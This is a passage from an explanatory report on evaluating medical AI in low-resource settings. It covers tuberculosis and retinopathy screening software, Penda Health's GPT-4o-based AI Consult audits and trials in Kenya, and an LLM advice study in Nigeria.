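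The better setting depends on what happens after a photograph is rejected. The strict setting is worthwhile if the worker can retake the photograph in a few seconds, but not if the patient is sent to a hospital 100 kilometres away. Some patients will need a specialist whatever the setting, because a cataract will spoil the second photograph as well. These results also come from stored images, and a worker with a queue of patients might ignore the model's prompts.

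### Tuberculosis software and its threshold

Chest X-ray software for tuberculosis typically gives each image a score, often between 0 and 100, for how closely it resembles the X-rays of people with the disease. The programme chooses a threshold and sends everyone who scores above it for a laboratory test. A score of 60 means that the image resembles tuberculosis more than an image with a score of 50 does, not that the person has a 60% chance of having the disease.

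The South African programme that had reached more than 450,000 people with its mobile clinics works this way. allAfrica also mentions a study that screened nearly 10,000 people in rural KwaZulu-Natal, and similar technology that checks Zimbabwean mining communities for silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. These are very different groups to screen. Silicosis and healed tuberculosis both leave marks that can resemble active tuberculosis, so they raise scores in people who don't need treatment. Advanced HIV can lower scores in people who have tuberculosis, because the disease then often looks less typical on an X-ray.

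The following invented figures show how much this can matter. Each group has 1,000 people, 20 of whom have tuberculosis:

| Group | Threshold | Cases found | People sent for a laboratory test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers | 40 | 19 | 250 | 95% | 76% |
| Villagers | 60 | 17 | 100 | 85% | 92% |
| Former miners | 40 | 20 | 480 | 100% | 53% |
| Former miners | 60 | 18 | 260 | 90% | 75% |
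| Patients with advanced HIV | 40 | 16 | 200 | 80% | 81% |
| Patients with advanced HIV | 60 | 12 | 90 | 60% | 92% |

A threshold of 60 may suit the villages if the laboratory can handle 100 tests. In the mining town the same threshold would send the laboratory more tests than it could handle, and among the HIV patients it would miss eight cases in 20, so no single threshold works for all three groups. The Indian eye study found differences of this kind among real patients, even though every site used the same software and camera. Across all 20 sites, the system picked out 72% of the eyes that needed hospital referral because of disease or an unreadable image, but at two sites it picked out 91% and 95%. Specificity was 86% overall and 88% at both of those sites.

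In 2021 the WHO recommended tuberculosis software as an alternative to human readers for people aged 15 and over. It advises programmes to calibrate the threshold locally. To do this, a programme X-rays a group of local people and gives them all the laboratory test, whatever their scores. Staff then work out how many cases they would have found at each threshold and how many tests they would have needed. They can choose the lowest threshold the laboratory has capacity for.

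This is simple in principle but expensive where few people have the disease. In the invented village, a thousand X-rays and a thousand laboratory tests would find only 20 cases. If the software detects 17 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 62% to 97%. Testing people who already have a cough would find more cases for the same money, but their disease is often more advanced and easier to see, so a threshold set on them could be too high for people who feel well.

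A software update can undo the work, because a new version may give the same X-ray a different score. If a programme has kept its X-rays and laboratory results, it can run the old images through the new version and choose again. Otherwise it must repeat the study or trust the manufacturer. In allAfrica, Rennie Naidoo similarly suggests testing a tool on data from the rural and urban clinics that will use it, adjusting its criteria and then testing it again.

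AI image reading needs separate evidence for children. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* (Muringathuparambil, Maharaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that children provide no more than about 3% of the images in the main general collections of chest X-rays that developers use. It also describes CAD4Kids, a tool for detecting childhood pneumonia that South African doctors and Dutch engineers developed together. The tool had 76% sensitivity and 80% specificity at a large hospital, and its performance varied with factors including whether a child had been exposed to HIV.

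Muringathuparambil and colleagues also tried MedGemma, Google's general-purpose medical model, on a child with confirmed tuberculosis. It described a patch in the left lung but did not suggest tuberculosis. One case can't establish an error rate, but it shows why a clinic shouldn't treat a general model as a free substitute for software tested for detecting tuberculosis.

### Power and connections

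The Singaporean eye model mentioned earlier stayed accurate in Zambia, but Shahid, Nisha and colleagues (2026) report in *Navigating ethical, regulatory, and implementation barriers to AI in healthcare* that problems with affordability and usability hindered its use. They list poor telecommunications, lack of internet access and electricity shortages among the reasons such tools fail in practice.

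X-ray departments have similar difficulties. Muringathuparambil and colleagues describe a large public health system with unreliable connections, ageing image archives and too little storage, where some hospitals still use equipment that doesn't produce digital images. Software that runs on the camera or a local computer avoids the slow uploads that delayed the Thai clinics. Some manufacturers of low-cost retinal cameras already include such software.

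A device that works offline and never reconnects can't send its images for review, and it may also run an old version with an old threshold. In a programme with thin oversight, exchanging data matters as much as reading images offline. Muringathuparambil and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement in which the device works offline and exchanges data whenever it can.

A misread photograph is harder to notice than a power cut or a slow connection because it doesn't prompt the same complaints. The nurse in Thailand knew that the internet was slow, the patients complained, and the researchers heard about it.

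### What happens after the result

In tuberculosis screening, a person with a high score usually coughs up sputum for a molecular test for the bacterium's DNA. Those who test positive start several months of antibiotics. In the invented village with a threshold of 60, the laboratory would confirm 17 cases and clear 83 people, so staff would learn within days how often the software raises false alarms. If that rate jumped after an update or in a new district, they could investigate. The test misses some cases and some people can't produce sputum, but its results don't depend on the AI.

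Nobody tests the people the software clears, so the programme has no record of the three among them who have tuberculosis. To find such cases, a programme has to test some people with low scores too. A single clinic would learn little from this, because if it tested 100 of the 900 people cleared, it would have about a 70% chance of finding no cases. A programme the size of South Africa's could learn much more. At the same rates, it would clear about 405,000 of 450,000 people, and testing 1% of those cleared would find 13 or 14 missed cases. That would be enough to estimate roughly how many cases the software misses, and it would add about 4,000 tests to the 45,000 the programme already needed.

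When an AI flags an eye image, a specialist has to examine the patient, usually after widening her pupils with drops, because no quick laboratory test can confirm the result. The specialist then decides whether she needs laser treatment, injections or only regular checks. If she doesn't make the journey, neither she nor the clinic learns whether the AI was right. Nunez do Rio and colleagues point out that sending every doubtful case to hospital makes a weak tool safer but overburdens eye departments, and that it works only if patients attend. Unless the hospital reports back, the AI's false alarms could go unrecorded at the clinic.

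Missed cases take longer to appear. A person with untreated tuberculosis often gets sicker within months and may come back with a worse cough, but may have infected family members by then. Retinopathy can progress for years without symptoms, so a missed case may not be caught until the next screening, and sight lost in the meantime is often lost permanently.

Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, used stored photographs of 5,738 Thai patients whom the programme had screened twice, two years apart. They simulated what would have happened if either the AI or the human graders had decided who needed treatment. At the first screening, 704 patients had disease that threatened their sight. The AI would have sent 35 of them home without a referral, and the graders would have sent home 185.

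Both the AI and the graders did worse at the second screening, with the AI's sensitivity falling from 95% to 90% and the graders' from 74% to 57%. Limwattanayingyong and colleagues suggest that the first round removed the obvious cases, so the second contained subtler ones and new, early-stage disease. A tool's accuracy in its first year may therefore overstate its accuracy in later years, even if neither the software nor the cameras change. The simulation also left out patients with unreadable images and anyone who didn't return for the second screening, who are probably among those at greatest risk.

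Some patients shouldn't wait two years for their next screening even if the AI reads their images correctly. A quarter of those with moderate retinopathy at the first screening had sight-threatening disease by the second, compared with 2% of those who had none. A programme could recall patients with moderate retinopathy sooner at little extra cost, because they made up about 5% of the people screened.

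If the AI wrongly clears a patient, a specialist who rereads the photograph may catch the error. Specialists can't reread every negative image, since more than 85% of the people screened in the simulation had a negative result. They can reread a random sample, as Brant and colleagues did, and find a fault before the next screening is due. Patients in the sample benefit only if someone can still reach them.

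## Audits of patient records from Kenyan clinics

The only record of an ordinary consultation is what the clinician wrote down, so researchers have reviewed these notes to evaluate LLMs that advise on such consultations. Two large reviews of this kind come from Penda Health, a Kenyan company.

Penda is a private social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, open day and night. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a supervised internship who can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. The clinics also have laboratories, pharmacies, electronic records and a team that investigates safety problems. They are short of doctors, but they have much better oversight than most places where people propose to use AI tools.

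### How AI Consult works

AI Consult, a tool in Penda's electronic record system, sends what the clinical officer has typed to OpenAI's GPT-4o and shows her the model's comments. The first version, introduced in February 2024, ran only when she clicked a button. She then chose the kind of feedback, from several paragraphs on the whole case to a short management plan.

The second version, from January 2025, runs by itself. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medicines) and moves on, the software sends GPT-4o the record so far, without the patient's name. The prompt also describes Penda's clinics, summarises the relevant guidelines and gives examples of problems at each level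 of seriousness. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green appears as a tick and means that the model found no concern.
- Yellow appears as a bell and means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red appears as a pop-up and means a serious concern. The clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but can then leave her decision unchanged.

In one published case, a clinician prescribed metronidazole, an antibiotic that also kills some parasites, to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, even though a stool test had found no parasites. The clinician removed the drug after a red alert flagged it as unnecessary.

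Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early prompts also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The missing questions were reasonable, but clinicians would have had to change their practice drastically to ask them all, so Penda made the threshold more lenient.

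### The safety audit of the first version

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined the button version in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, published in *Nature Health*. Clinicians used it in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. The researchers drew a random sample of the consultations in which clinicians had asked for the fullest feedback, and Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 records. They compared the notes written before the advice, the advice itself and the final notes.

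The doctors had safety concerns about 547 (37%) of the clinicians' initial notes, most often because of an inappropriate medicine or a missing diagnosis. They thought the possible harm was severe or life-threatening in 137 cases. These notes are a useful comparison because they record what clinicians planned before reading the advice.

GPT-4o's advice entirely or mostly followed local guidelines in 99% of cases. In 50 cases (3.4%), it contained hallucinations, which the researchers define as fabricated or clinically inaccurate information. In one case, GPT-4o interpreted "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. In another, it treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal without allowing for Nairobi's altitude.

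In 115 encounters (7.8%), the advice included a recommendation that could harm the patient. The doctors classed 37 of these as major concerns and 78 as minor. The final notes reflected the harmful advice in 67 cases, fully in 25 and partly in 42. Penda's quality team checked later records and incident reports for these patients and found no resulting harm.

Clinicians made no changes in response to the advice in 917 encounters (62%), including 362 in which it could have helped them correct a risky plan. In the other 552, they changed something, usually the treatment.

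The abstract overstates how often these changes fully removed a risk present in the initial notes. It gives the number as 118 (12.1%), but 118 is 21% of the 552 amended cases. According to the full paper, the changes fully removed the risk in 67 encounters (12.1%) and partly removed it in another 51.

The invented example earlier assumed 50 pieces of harmful advice per 1,000 patients, of which staff followed 60%. The audit found 78 per 1,000, and the final notes reflected 58% of them, or about 46. Clinicians also removed or reduced an existing risk in about 80 per 1,000. This suggests a net benefit, but both counts mix serious risks with trivial ones, and the audit had no comparison group to show which risks clinicians would have corrected anyway.

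### Did clinicians prefer the bad advice?

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. Clinicians reduced a risk in 118 of the 480 cases where the LLM gave useful guidance about one, or 25%, compared with the 58% for harmful advice. (The paper gives 22%, apparently because it also counts risky notes for which the LLM gave no useful guidance.)

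The gap between the two percentages looks like automation bias, which the planted-error experiments make plausible, but some of it probably arises because the percentages measure different behaviour. In a later check of the major concerns, the researchers found that most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. A clinician who then did nothing could count as following bad advice, because the final notes would still reflect it. To count as following good advice, a clinician had to change something. The published totals don't show how much of the gap comes from this difference.

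The count of harmful recommendations also depends on the reviewer. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. Penda's staff had earlier audited 100 cases from the first version and rated none of the answers unsafe. If 7.8% of that version's answers were harmful by the same standard, the chance of finding none in 100 cases would be about one in 3,000. Penda's staff must have used a more lenient standard or audited very different cases.

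The later audit is more credible because it used outside doctors, but it wasn't fully independent of Penda. Three of its ten authors worked there, and two of them were among the four doctors who set the standard answers for training the reviewers.

### The study of 39,849 visits

Korom and colleagues studied the second version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. For the others, the software recorded alerts without showing them to anyone, which Penda calls shadow mode. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579.

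Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. OpenAI also paid for the study, took part in the analysis and chose the 108 doctors who rated the records. The doctors didn't know about AI Consult or which group a visit belonged to, which protects the result from deliberate favouritism. They rated a random sample of 5,666 visits on a five-point scale, where the two lowest scores meant a clinically meaningful error.

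The main analysis covers the visits from March onwards. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in taking patient histories and 10% fewer in choosing tests.

Those are relative reductions. The paper's figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, and the share with a diagnostic error from about 35% to 29%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary on the study, warns that unusually high initial error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the reductions. A clinic that makes fewer errors would have fewer to prevent, but many clinics in poor settings may be worse than Penda's.

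The raters also often disagreed. When two of them scored the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement should mostly shrink the measured difference between the groups, so the true effect could be larger.

Raters found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the last alert about treatment was green, compared with 54% where it was yellow and 68% where it was red. The colours therefore distinguished riskier visits from safer ones, but by the raters' standards, a green alert did not reliably mean that the treatment was right. The colours had no clear relation to the rate of errors in choosing tests.

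### Ignored alerts and the coaching that followed

At first, red alerts made little difference. Penda counted a visit as "left in red" if the last alert in at least one category was red. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits in both groups were left in red, although only one group could see the alerts. About 45% of visits with AI Consult had begun with a red alert, so most of those alerts seem to have gone unresolved.

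Some clinicians may have disagreed with the alerts, but others got them too late to make proper use of them. The software slowed down when many people used it at once, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect her medicine. Penda cut the software's average response time to under three seconds and coached clinicians to type during the consultation and wait for the feedback.

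From March, Penda added more active coaching:

- Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly feedback.
- Training sessions used real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert.
- Clinicians received their own left-in-red rate and saw how they ranked against their peers.
- Managers publicly recognised people and clinics that used the tool well.

The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others. Treatment errors were 4% lower with AI Consult in the first month, a difference that could have been due to chance, and 13% lower afterward. Coaching probably explains some of the improvement, but Penda had also repaired the software and revised the prompts during the first month, and the study can't separate these effects.

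Coaching did not reach every clinician either. By the end, the best tenth of clinicians left almost no visits in red, but the worst tenth had started to slip back. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians were generally disengaged. A programme that relies on alerts may therefore give the least protection to patients whose clinicians most need checking.

Ranking clinicians by how many red alerts they leave unresolved also gives them a reason to clear alerts that are wrong. One clinician complained that the software kept marking injections red even after the notes showed that the patient was vomiting everything. The study didn't measure how often coached clinicians gave in to mistaken alerts, so it is unclear whether coaching encourages judgement or obedience.

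The share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, but barely changed among those without it. This is encouraging because critics fear that such tools erode skills, and these clinicians seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes before the software pointed them out. But they may partly have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. Ten weeks is also a short time, and nobody tested the clinicians without the tool afterwards.

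### Longer visits and two deaths

Clinicians with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. The difference was largest in visits with many alerts, so clinicians probably spent much of the extra time dealing with them. A clinician who saw patients without a break for eight hours would see about 29 instead of 37. On a quiet day, Penda could presumably still see everyone. In a clinic where some patients already go home unseen, losing eight consultations could do more harm than the tool prevents.

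Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven about patients in the AI group and five about the others. Each group had one death. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without AI Consult. The software was running in shadow mode, so the clinician couldn't see its several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs.

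The other patient was a baby with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen, whose clinician did have AI Consult. The software recommended checking the baby's breathing again and giving oxygen. This was early in the first month, when red alerts didn't always appear on the screen and Penda didn't yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings.

Korom and colleagues think clinicians might have prevented both deaths if they had used the tool correctly. The alerts support this, since they concerned the right organs and the right treatment. But almost half of all visits began with a red alert, so investigators who look back at any death have a good chance of finding one. It is also unknown whether oxygen or a closer examination would have saved these two patients.

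The paper reports no case in which AI Consult's advice actively caused harm. This is reassuring about obvious disasters but is little evidence about ordinary errors. The raters' scores imply treatment errors in roughly 20,000 of the study's visits, but staff filed only 12 reports. Many of those errors were surely minor, but a reporting system that catches so few of the clinicians' own mistakes would probably miss most of the software's too. Many clinics have worse reporting systems than Penda's.

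### How both reviews can be right

One review found harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters, and the other found that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. They examined different things:

| | Agweyu and colleagues | Korom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Button, with no Kenyan guidelines in the prompt | Automatic alerts, with guidelines in the prompt |
| Period | July to September 2024 | January to April 2025 |
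| Visits | Those where the clinician asked for full feedback | Those in both groups, whether or not the clinician used the advice |
| Support for clinicians | Training when the tool was introduced | Training, then active coaching from March |
| Comparison | Notes before and after the advice | Notes by clinicians with and without access |
| Main count | Risks in the advice and in the notes | Errors in the final notes |

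If AI Consult causes one treatment error and prevents two, the safety audit records the harmful advice, while the 2025 study records a net reduction of one error. The study's 13% reduction in treatment errors already includes any errors that the tool introduced, provided the raters could see them in the notes. That makes it a better guide than the audit to whether patients as a group received better care, but it can't identify the patients who received worse care because of the tool. The safety audit can identify some of them, and Penda would need that information to fix the prompts.

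The two versions used the same family of model, so a much better model is unlikely to explain the difference. The new prompts and automatic alerts may have reduced harmful advice as well as increasing the use of good advice, but the 2025 study didn't repeat the safety audit's count, so it doesn't show whether the 7.8% has fallen.

### What the notes leave out

Like AI Consult, the doctors who reviewed the records relied on what the clinician typed, so they could miss the same errors. If a clinician never asks a man with a fever whether he has visited a malarial part of Kenya, a diagnosis of flu may fit the notes perfectly and earn a high score even though he has malaria. In three of the 12 safety reports, AI Consult couldn't have changed the outcome because the history or documentation was limited.

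A clinician who listens to a child's chest but doesn't record it gets the same score as one who never listened. Notes can also overstate care, as when a clinician types "chest clear" out of habit without listening. Raters found that 45% of records from clinicians without AI Consult lacked an examination of the relevant parts of the body, compared with 34% of records from clinicians with it. Either the clinicians with AI Consult examined more patients properly, or they recorded more of the examinations they did.

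This is a serious problem for a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group. Typing the extra 110 characters takes far less than three minutes, so the longer visits suggest that clinicians were doing more than writing, though reading alerts also takes time. Ratings by OpenAI's own models showed a larger drop in treatment errors, about 20%, than doctors' ratings did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because an LLM had already been judging the notes as clinicians wrote them.

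A record also can't show why a clinician changed her notes. She may have ordered a test because of the AI's advice, or she may have already planned to order it but not yet typed it. Agweyu and colleagues attributed a change to the AI if it matched the advice and differed from the earlier notes, so they would have credited the AI in both cases.

Most importantly, the notes usually stop when the patient leaves. Penda calls patients eight days later, but in the 2025 study it reached fewer than 40% of them. Of those reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The patients who didn't answer may have been well and busy, or they may have been in hospital.

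Even the patients who answer may be poor judges of their treatment. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients who expected medicine and got it were more satisfied, whether or not they needed it. A clinic that measured quality by how many patients went elsewhere could therefore mistake needless antibiotics for good care.

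Researchers have since looked beyond the notes. In Nigeria, a doctor saw the same patients as the health worker, which made it possible to check what record reviewers miss. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Penda in which AI Consult again led to better-rated notes, but treatment failure within 14 days did not differ significantly between the groups.

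## Trials in Kenya and Nigeria

In both the Kenyan trial and the Nigerian study, reviewers who read the notes thought the LLM had improved care, but measures that didn't depend on the notes showed little or no improvement.

### How the Kenyan trial worked

The Kenyan trial took place in Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who had learned from the tool would also apply that knowledge to patients in the group treated without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347, excluding those they couldn't reach and those who had seen more than one clinician.

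Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They lost touch with 90 patients, or about 1%, whereas Penda's calls in the earlier study had failed to reach more than 60%. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which reported problems counted as treatment failure. The definition covered returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned hospital or emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

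This outcome is much closer to what patients care about than a score for notes, but a patient who comes back with the same cough counts as much as one who dies. It also misses benefits that take longer than two weeks to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described such a case to NPR in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. The trial would have recorded a success if she had sent him home and he had seemed well for two weeks.

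### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. The main analysis nevertheless gave an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), meaning the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool.

The adjustment allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians. Random assignment made the two groups of clinicians almost equal in size, but it left them unevenly spread across the clinics. At Zimmerman, the clinic with the most patients in the trial, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman tended to do worse whoever treated them, the raw figures would wrongly blame the tool. An invented example shows how this can reverse a result:

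| Invented example | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 400 (1.0%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 31 of 1,400 (2.2%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients were at the clinic with more failures. Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the reversal in their own data, so this is only the most likely explanation. A few busy clinicians with unusually high failure rates could also have caused it.

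The adjusted figure is probably the better estimate, but it doesn't establish a benefit either, as it is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Adjusting for further differences, such as patients' ages and clinicians' experience, gave an odds ratio of 0.72, with an interval that also included no effect. The estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 separate confirmations, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

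Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant. This is misleading because slightly more patients had treatment failures with the tool than without it. The 23% is a difference in the odds of failure after adjustment.

### A trial built to find a large effect

The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect from software whose advice clinicians could ignore. If the tool prevented a quarter of failures, a trial of this size would have had only about a one in three chance of finding a significant difference, assuming clinicians varied as much as the researchers had planned for. They attribute the trial's limited precision to a lower failure rate than expected. But the rate without the tool was 2.0%, as planned, so the more important mistake was probably expecting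 such a large effect.

The earlier study at Penda suggests how small the effect might be. Its raters found treatment errors in about 570 of every 1,000 visits without AI Consult and about 80 fewer with it. In the trial, only 20 patients per 1,000 had a treatment failure without the tool. Even if treatment errors caused all of those failures, only about one error in 28 led to a failure. At that rate, preventing 80 typical errors would prevent about three failures per 1,000 patients, and a trial would need roughly 95,000 patients to detect that reliably. The effect could be larger if the tool mainly prevents the most dangerous errors.

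The comparison group may also have made the effect look smaller. Penda had introduced AI Consult in February 2024, and the earlier study ended four days before the trial began, so many clinicians in the group without the tool had probably used it already. If they had learned from it, as the falling number of initial red alerts in the earlier study suggests, the trial partly compared clinicians who still had the tool with clinicians who had recently lost it. Clinicians in the two groups also worked side by side and could discuss cases.

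### Better notes, similar treatment

The panel of family physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis, 71% higher for the treatment plan and 68% higher for completeness. But clinicians with the tool could copy its suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be the LLM's own text, which is weak evidence of what the clinician did for the patient.

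Agweyu and colleagues also compared some specific decisions, which barely differed with and without the tool. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38°C, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults they assessed with the tool and 5.5% without it, and malnutrition in 38% of the young children they assessed with the tool and 36% without it. All these differences could be due to chance. Some of the groups were small, so the trial could have failed to detect an improvement in these decisions. But a large improvement in care should have appeared in more than the ratings of the notes.

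The cost results were more encouraging. Antibiotic spending was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the LLM cost 4 cents, not counting the cost of building and supporting the software. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the three extra minutes per visit in the earlier study had almost disappeared.

### What clinicians did with red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 plainly unsafe or inappropriate. In all, it rated 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

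Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered 716 of these responses (71.6%) unjustified. In at least 634 of those 716 cases, the panel had rated the advice safe, and in at least 521, the clinician had not fully followed it. Clinicians in this sample therefore seem to have neglected good advice much more often than they accepted dangerous advice.

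This looks like the opposite of automation bias, which the experiments with Pakistani doctors were designed to detect. But the panel worked from records, and a clinician may have had a good reason for ignoring an alert and not written it down. The sample also includes only red alerts, so it can't show how often a green tick reassured a clinician who was making a mistake.

Making alerts harder to ignore would probably help if the panel is right about them, but would push clinicians into mistakes if the panel has overrated the advice. The trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, so it doesn't show what Penda's earlier coaching might have achieved.

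### Harms too rare to measure

Thirty-three patients had serious adverse events during the trial, of whom 27 went into hospital and six died. Independent reviewers concluded that the tool had caused none of these events. In the main comparison, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital. The odds ratio was again 0.77, but the confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented most such events or nearly doubled them.

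If bad advice from the tool killed one patient in 2,000, the trial would be expected to include two or three of these deaths, with about a one in ten chance of including none. Two extra deaths among several others would be hard to notice, and a reviewer might not connect them with the tool if it had only failed to give a warning. But in a country that used the tool for 10 million consultations a year, the same rate would mean 5,000 deaths. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, for whom a mistake could matter most.

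Jishnu Das and Sam Watson, two academics whom PATH hired, calculated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions. Bilal Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer and one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public it would need about 139,000. A rough calculation gives a similar number. Without the tool, about 3.7 patients per 1,000 died or went into hospital. Researchers would need about 120,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter fall in that rate, and more once they allowed for differences between clinicians.

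Penda's clinics enrolled about 9,700 patients in 12 weeks. At that pace, a trial of 139,000 would take more than three years, and the clinics would probably be using a different model by then. The researchers and their partners decided not to extend the trial. Routine use could eventually supply enough patients, but only if someone records their outcomes.

The abstract says that LLM assistance "was safe", but the discussion rightly warns against treating the lack of a difference as evidence of equal safety. An independent safety board protected patients during the trial. It reviewed the results early on and could recommend stopping. The medical device regulator, Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board, provided less protection because it had decided that the tool fell outside its remit.

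Mateen told Michigan Public that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who wasn't involved in the trial, warned in the same article that even approved AI can cause harm and needs continuing oversight.

### A second examination in Nigeria

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, a working paper that has not been through peer review, avoided relying on notes alone by having a doctor examine the same patients. Their study covered 660 visits to two private clinics in the Nigerian city of Kano in early 2025. Each visit went as follows:

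1. One of 21 community health extension workers examined the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and treatment.
2. An LLM commented on the plan, and the worker wrote a second version.
3. A doctor examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
5. Later, usually that evening or the next day, the doctor judged both of the worker's plans without being told which one came after the LLM's comments.

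No patient was treated on the LLM's advice. This protected patients, but it means the study can't show whether the advice would have helped anyone recover. The workers knew that they were being watched and that nobody would carry out their plans, so they may have behaved differently from usual.

Because of a software error, the doctors always saw the original plan first until 25 February, and they tended to judge whichever plan they saw first more harshly. Abaluck and colleagues therefore used the doctors' judgements only from the 491 later visits, about 450 of which had complete ratings.

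After reading the LLM's comments, the workers changed the tests in 33% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%. In 95% of visits, they said the LLM had helped them provide better care. But the doctors who had examined the patients found an error in about 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The doctors judged the two versions equally harmful in about half of the cases and were almost evenly divided over which was more harmful in the rest.

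The share of plans missing a necessary medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, and the share missing necessary care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. The share missing a diagnosis stayed at 43%, and tests the doctors considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

### Why the academics and the on-site doctors disagreed

Three academic doctors in Kano, with more training than the on-site doctors, reviewed the plans for 59 of the patients. Two of them rated each case, also without knowing which plan was which. The table shows the share of original plans with each problem, followed by the change after the LLM's comments in percentage points:

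| Problem in the plan | On-site doctors, about 450 patients | On-site doctors, the 59 patients | Academics, the same 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 64% (−0.9) | 93% (−3.6) | 63% (−15.8) |
| Short-term harm | 52% (−1.8) | 91% (−5.0) | 50% (−12.5) |
| Risk of long-term harm | 9% (−0.9) | 47% (−6.5) | 20% (−8.4) |

Only the academics' changes were statistically significant. The academics' figures don't apply to all the patients, because the researchers had chosen cases in which the on-site doctor thought the original plan very harmful or saw a large difference between the two versions, so the fair comparison is between the last two columns. The two groups gave similar estimates for long-term harm, and with only 59 patients, the difference in their estimates for errors could just about be due to chance. They differed most clearly in which plan they preferred. The academics favoured the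 revised plan much more often than the original, while the on-site doctors showed no clear preference.

Abaluck and colleagues reviewed the cases and concluded that high blood pressure explained much of the disagreement. In one published example, a woman with a painful leg joint had a blood pressure of 163/107. The LLM's comments began with her blood pressure and warned that naproxen, the painkiller in the worker's plan, could raise it further. The academics seem to have valued such advice more than the on-site doctors did.

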